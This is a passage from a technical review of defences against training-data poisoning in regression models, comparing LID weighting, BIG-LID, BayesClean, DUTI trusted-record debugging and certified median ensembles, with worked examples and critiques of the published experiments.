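Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, look for poison before fitting any model. They use local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, and the dimension is 2. For a point whose k nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁ to r_k, the largest being r_max, the estimate is

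LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_max)].

The defence divides the average local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of a point's neighbours by the point's own LID. In the house-price data with 20% poison, this ratio tended to be higher for poisoned points, although the two groups overlapped. The defence gives every point a weight between 0 and 1 in the regression rather than discarding suspicious points. If v is the ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weight is 1 − √(2v − v²). A point with v = 0.1 loses 44% of its weight, and a point with v = 0.5 loses 87%.

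The defender does not need to know how many points are poisoned. A second version sets the weights by comparing the ratios of known genuine and known poisoned points, which the defender could obtain by simulating an attack.

The table compares TRIM with the version that uses no knowledge of the attack. It gives the change in test MSE relative to undefended ridge regression, averaged over poisoning rates up to 20%. The attack is a form of OptP that starts with responses at 0 or 1.

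| Dataset | Features | LID weights | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | −67% | −38% |
| Radio transmitters (simulated) | 111 | +0.3% | +32% |
| Loans | 88 | −12% | −2% |
| Electrical grid | 12 | −3% | −7% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | −76% | −86% |

LID weighting had a lower error than TRIM in six of the ten tests, which include tests of a milder form of the attack. It did worse than TRIM in three of the four tests on the grid and hardware data. When the data have few features, the LID values of genuine and poisoned points fall in the same narrow range.

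According to the text, poisoning raised the undefended model's error on the house data by 25.6%. But one defence reduced the average undefended error there by 87%, which would leave an error far below the clean model's, so 25.6 is probably a multiple, not a percentage.

Weerasinghe and colleagues also found a serious problem in the code that Jagielski and colleagues published for TRIM. The code placed the poisoned points after the genuine ones and began by fitting the first n rows, so TRIM started from exactly the genuine data. If the 2018 results came from this code, they show that TRIM can stay close to a good solution, but not that it can find one from a random start. Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows before running TRIM, which may explain why it did so much worse in their tests than in 2018.

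The formula for the LID defence suggests that it relies on assumptions about the attack, although it was presented as making none. Suppose a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 9, 9, 9.5 and 10. Its estimated LID is about 15, which is high, so its ratio tends to be low and the defence gives it a high weight. If one neighbour moves to a distance of 1, the estimate falls to 1.6, the ratio rises and the defence gives the point less weight. The defence therefore catches poisoned points that lie close to one another or to the genuine points the attacker copied, but an isolated poisoned point could keep nearly its full weight.

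*Closing the BIG-LID*, a follow-up by Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues for non-linear regression, also uses each point's effect on the model. The defence first selects the training points where a small change would most affect the error on a validation set. This group should contain roughly equal numbers of genuine and poisoned points, which makes the two easier to separate by LID. The defence then reduces the weight of the suspected points, retrains the model and repeats the process. The team report that BIG-LID did better than a range of recent defences and withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. They also found that influence on the validation error was not enough on its own to identify poison.

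### BayesClean: the model's own uncertainty

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed BayesClean to counter the stealthy attacks that defeated TRIM in their 2026 tests. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a probability distribution for each response instead of a single value.

1. Fit a Bayesian regression to all the training points, estimating the noise level and the strength of the penalty on the weights from the data.
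2. For each point, compute the predicted mean μ and the predictive standard deviation σ. The variance σ² is the estimated noise plus the uncertainty about the coefficients at that point.
3. Accept points within 0.5σ of the prediction, reject those beyond 1.5σ, and flag those in between for inspection.
4. Train the final model on the accepted points.

In the experiments, the team rejected the flagged points too, so only the 0.5σ cut-off mattered. The band widens as poison raises the estimated noise.

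In the synthetic example where TRIM began to miss poison once the poisoning rate reached about 24%, BayesClean still filtered it out at 30%. On the four real datasets, BayesClean was about as good as the other defences at low poisoning rates when the attacker did not try to hide. It outperformed TRIM, SEVER and Proda once the rate passed about 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. As the rate rose, its benefit was steadier than theirs and sometimes grew. The same linear filter also helped to protect neural networks, though less reliably.

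Part of this advantage may come from discarding more data. BayesClean could reject any number of points, whereas the defences it was compared with rejected a fixed 40% and so kept some poison at the highest poisoning rate. A comparison with TRIM set to discard 60% would show how much the Bayesian model itself contributes.

If the genuine noise is normal with standard deviation σ, a two-sided band of ±0.5σ around the prediction would reject 62% of genuine points, and a one-sided limit at 0.5σ would reject 31%. The paper's formula accepts a point when |y| ≤ |μ + 0.5σ|, so the share it rejects depends on where the prediction μ lies relative to zero and does not consistently match either figure.

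| Prediction μ | Share of genuine points that the printed formula rejects |
|---|---|
| 3σ | 31% |
| 0 | 62% |
| −0.5σ | 100% |
| −3σ | 69% |

The printed formula would also bias the model. The points it keeps lie on average 0.5σ below the line where predictions are high and 1.1σ above it where they are low, so refitting would flatten the line. The team standardised their data, so many predictions would have been negative. Their text describes a confidence interval around the prediction, so the formula is probably a misprint for |y − μ| ≤ 0.5σ, in which case the figure is 62%.

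Such a narrow band corrects the model only slowly. Suppose poison has shifted the whole line by a small amount and the genuine noise is normal. Refitting to the genuine points within half a standard deviation of the shifted line removes only 8% of the shift, because the average of those points is still close to that line. BayesClean makes only one pass. A band of two genuine standard deviations on each side would remove 77%. BayesClean should therefore work best when poison has greatly inflated σ, because the band is then wide compared with the genuine noise and should also reject fewer genuine points.

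High-leverage points are another likely weakness. If the penalty on the weights is weak, the predictive variance at a training point is about s²(1 + h), where s² is the estimated noise variance and h is the point's leverage. Higher leverage therefore widens the band, and it also shrinks the point's residual. A point with leverage 0.9 can lie 6.9s from the model fitted without it and still be accepted, while the limit for a point with almost no leverage is about 0.5s.

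The stealthy attack may also have suited the defence. The risk of detection, by the paper's formula, is lowest for poisoned points one residual standard deviation above or below the clean line. BayesClean rejects points beyond half a predictive standard deviation, which can exclude many of these poisoned points. An attacker who knew the cut-off could move the poison closer to the line, but the researchers did not test such an attack.

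### DUTI: a few trusted records

Debugging Using Trusted Items (DUTI) relies on a small set of records that an expert has checked. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, designed it for training sets with wrong responses, whether or not an attacker caused them. DUTI searches for the smallest set of changes to the training responses that would make the retrained model agree with the trusted records. For regression, it chooses a change δᵢ for each training response to minimise

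(1/m) Σ cⱼ(f(x̃ⱼ) − ỹⱼ)² + (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ − δᵢ)² + (γ/n) Σ |δᵢ|.

Here f is the model retrained on the changed responses, n is the number of training points, and (x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ) are the m trusted records, each with a confidence cⱼ. The second term makes the changed responses consistent with the model, and the third keeps most of the changes at zero, as LASSO does with weights. DUTI starts with γ just low enough to change at least one response, then halves it repeatedly until it has flagged more points than the expert is willing to check. The size of each change also suggests a corrected response.

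In the warfarin example, five genuine carriers of a rare gene variant need 20 mg a week, and six false records list 40 mg. Without trusted data, the smallest change that makes all eleven records agree is to raise the genuine doses to 40 mg, a total of 100 mg compared with 120 mg for lowering the false ones. One trusted carrier with a dose of 20 mg, if given enough confidence, rules out this solution, and DUTI flags the false records. If none of the trusted patients carries the variant, the trusted data contain no evidence of the dose carriers need.

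In their 2026 tests, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave DUTI trusted records equal to about 3% of each training set. It performed well on most datasets, including at high poisoning rates, but poorly on the Boston house prices, and they do not say why.

| Dataset | Trusted records | Coefficients in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 101 | 89 |
| Heart disease | 48 | 29 |
| Boston house prices | 8 | 14 |
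| Appliance energy | 296 | 17 |

Boston was the only dataset with fewer trusted records than coefficients. Eight records cannot determine 14 coefficients, so many different models, including badly poisoned ones, could fit all eight records. This plausibly explains the Boston result, though the Boston training set was also by far the smallest.

The published version of DUTI changes only responses, although its designers say that extending it to features is straightforward. It also depends on the trusted records being correct. An attacker who can tamper with them could make DUTI flag genuine data for the expert to check.

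### Certified regression: limiting the damage

None of the defences above guarantees anything about a single prediction, such as the dose for one patient. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) provide such a guarantee in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* by adapting a voting method for classifiers. Their simplest version for general models works as follows.

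1. Divide the training records into T separate blocks, where T is odd, using a fixed rule that depends only on each record's contents.
2. Train one model on each block.
3. Predict the median of the T models' predictions.

Adding or deleting one record affects only one block, and so at most one model. Suppose 101 models predict a patient's dose and 90 of them predict at most 45 mg. The median stays at or below 45 mg as long as at least 51 models do, so an attacker has to corrupt at least 40 models to push it higher. In general, if V models predict no more than the limit, the number of added or deleted records that the prediction can withstand is

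R = V − (T + 1)/2,

which is 39 here. A lower limit works the same way, and a prediction with both limits has the smaller of the two values of R.

The proof requires no assumptions about the data, the type of model or the poisoned points. It allows for the attacker having complete control of every affected model, so poisoned points gain no advantage by fitting well. The guarantee also holds for data that is already poisoned. If an attacker has added at most R records, deleting them would recover the genuine data, and an ensemble trained on that data would also predict at most 45 mg.

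The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. Even if all the models agree, R is only (T − 1)/2. To protect a warfarin prediction against 2% poison, or about 114 of the 5,700 records, the defender would need at least 229 models. Each would train on about 25 patients, far too few to determine 168 coefficients.

More elaborate versions get stronger guarantees from the same data. Some models stay within the limit whichever single record is deleted from their block, so an attacker needs at least two deletions to corrupt each of them. If this held for all 90 models in the example, R would rise from 39 to 79. Checking it means retraining each model once for every record in its block, and the guarantee then covers only deletions. It is still useful against an attacker who has only added records, since deleting those records would recover the genuine data. Another version trains models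 on overlapping blocks and uses an optimisation program to work out how many changes the attacker needs.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested these methods on five regression datasets. They counted a prediction as certified only if it was guaranteed to stay close to the true response, for example within 15% of a house's price or three years of a country's life expectancy. The best ensemble combined overlapping blocks with the deletion check. On two datasets of about 2,600 records each, it certified half of the test predictions against the deletion of 1% of the training records, or about 26 records.

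A simpler method predicts the median response of a point's nearest neighbours in the training data. It certified 30% of predictions for house prices in Ames, Iowa, against additions or deletions amounting to 4% of the training set, or about 100 records. The predictions it could certify withstood more changes than those of the ensembles, but it could certify far fewer of them.

Dividing the data more finely raised the number of changes a prediction could withstand but made the models less accurate. With the finest divisions, the ensembles' best certified accuracy was up to 28% below the accuracy of an ordinary model trained on all the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend using as few blocks as the expected amount of poison allows.

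A certified prediction can also be stable and wrong. If five carriers of a gene variant are spread over 101 blocks, at least 96 models are trained without any carriers, and the median prediction does not account for the variant. Six false carriers could corrupt at most six models and would barely change the prediction, but genuine carriers would still get the dose for non-carriers.

These experiments did not include TRIM. Its guarantee is hard to compare with a certificate because the TRIM theorem limits the average error on an unknown subset of the genuine training points, while a certificate covers one chosen prediction. The table compares what each defence needs and how it handles poison that fits the model well.

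| Defence | Information used | Needs the number of poisoned points? | Needs trusted data? | When poison fits the model well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Residuals | Yes | No | Keeps it and discards genuine points |
| SEVER | Residuals multiplied by features | Not in theory, but the tests used it | No | Can remove it if its features are extreme |
| LID weighting | Distances between points | No | No | Depends on where the poison lies, not on its fit |
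| BIG-LID | Effect on validation error, and distances | No | Needs a validation set | Can reduce its weight if its distances look unusual |
| BayesClean | Residuals relative to predictive uncertainty | No, but needs a cut-off | No | Keeps it if it lies inside the band |
| DUTI | Agreement with trusted records | No, but needs a limit on points to check | Yes | Can flag it if the trusted records cover the affected cases |
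| Certified ensembles | Predictions of models trained on separate data | Only to judge whether R is large enough | No | The guarantee holds for up to R added or deleted records |
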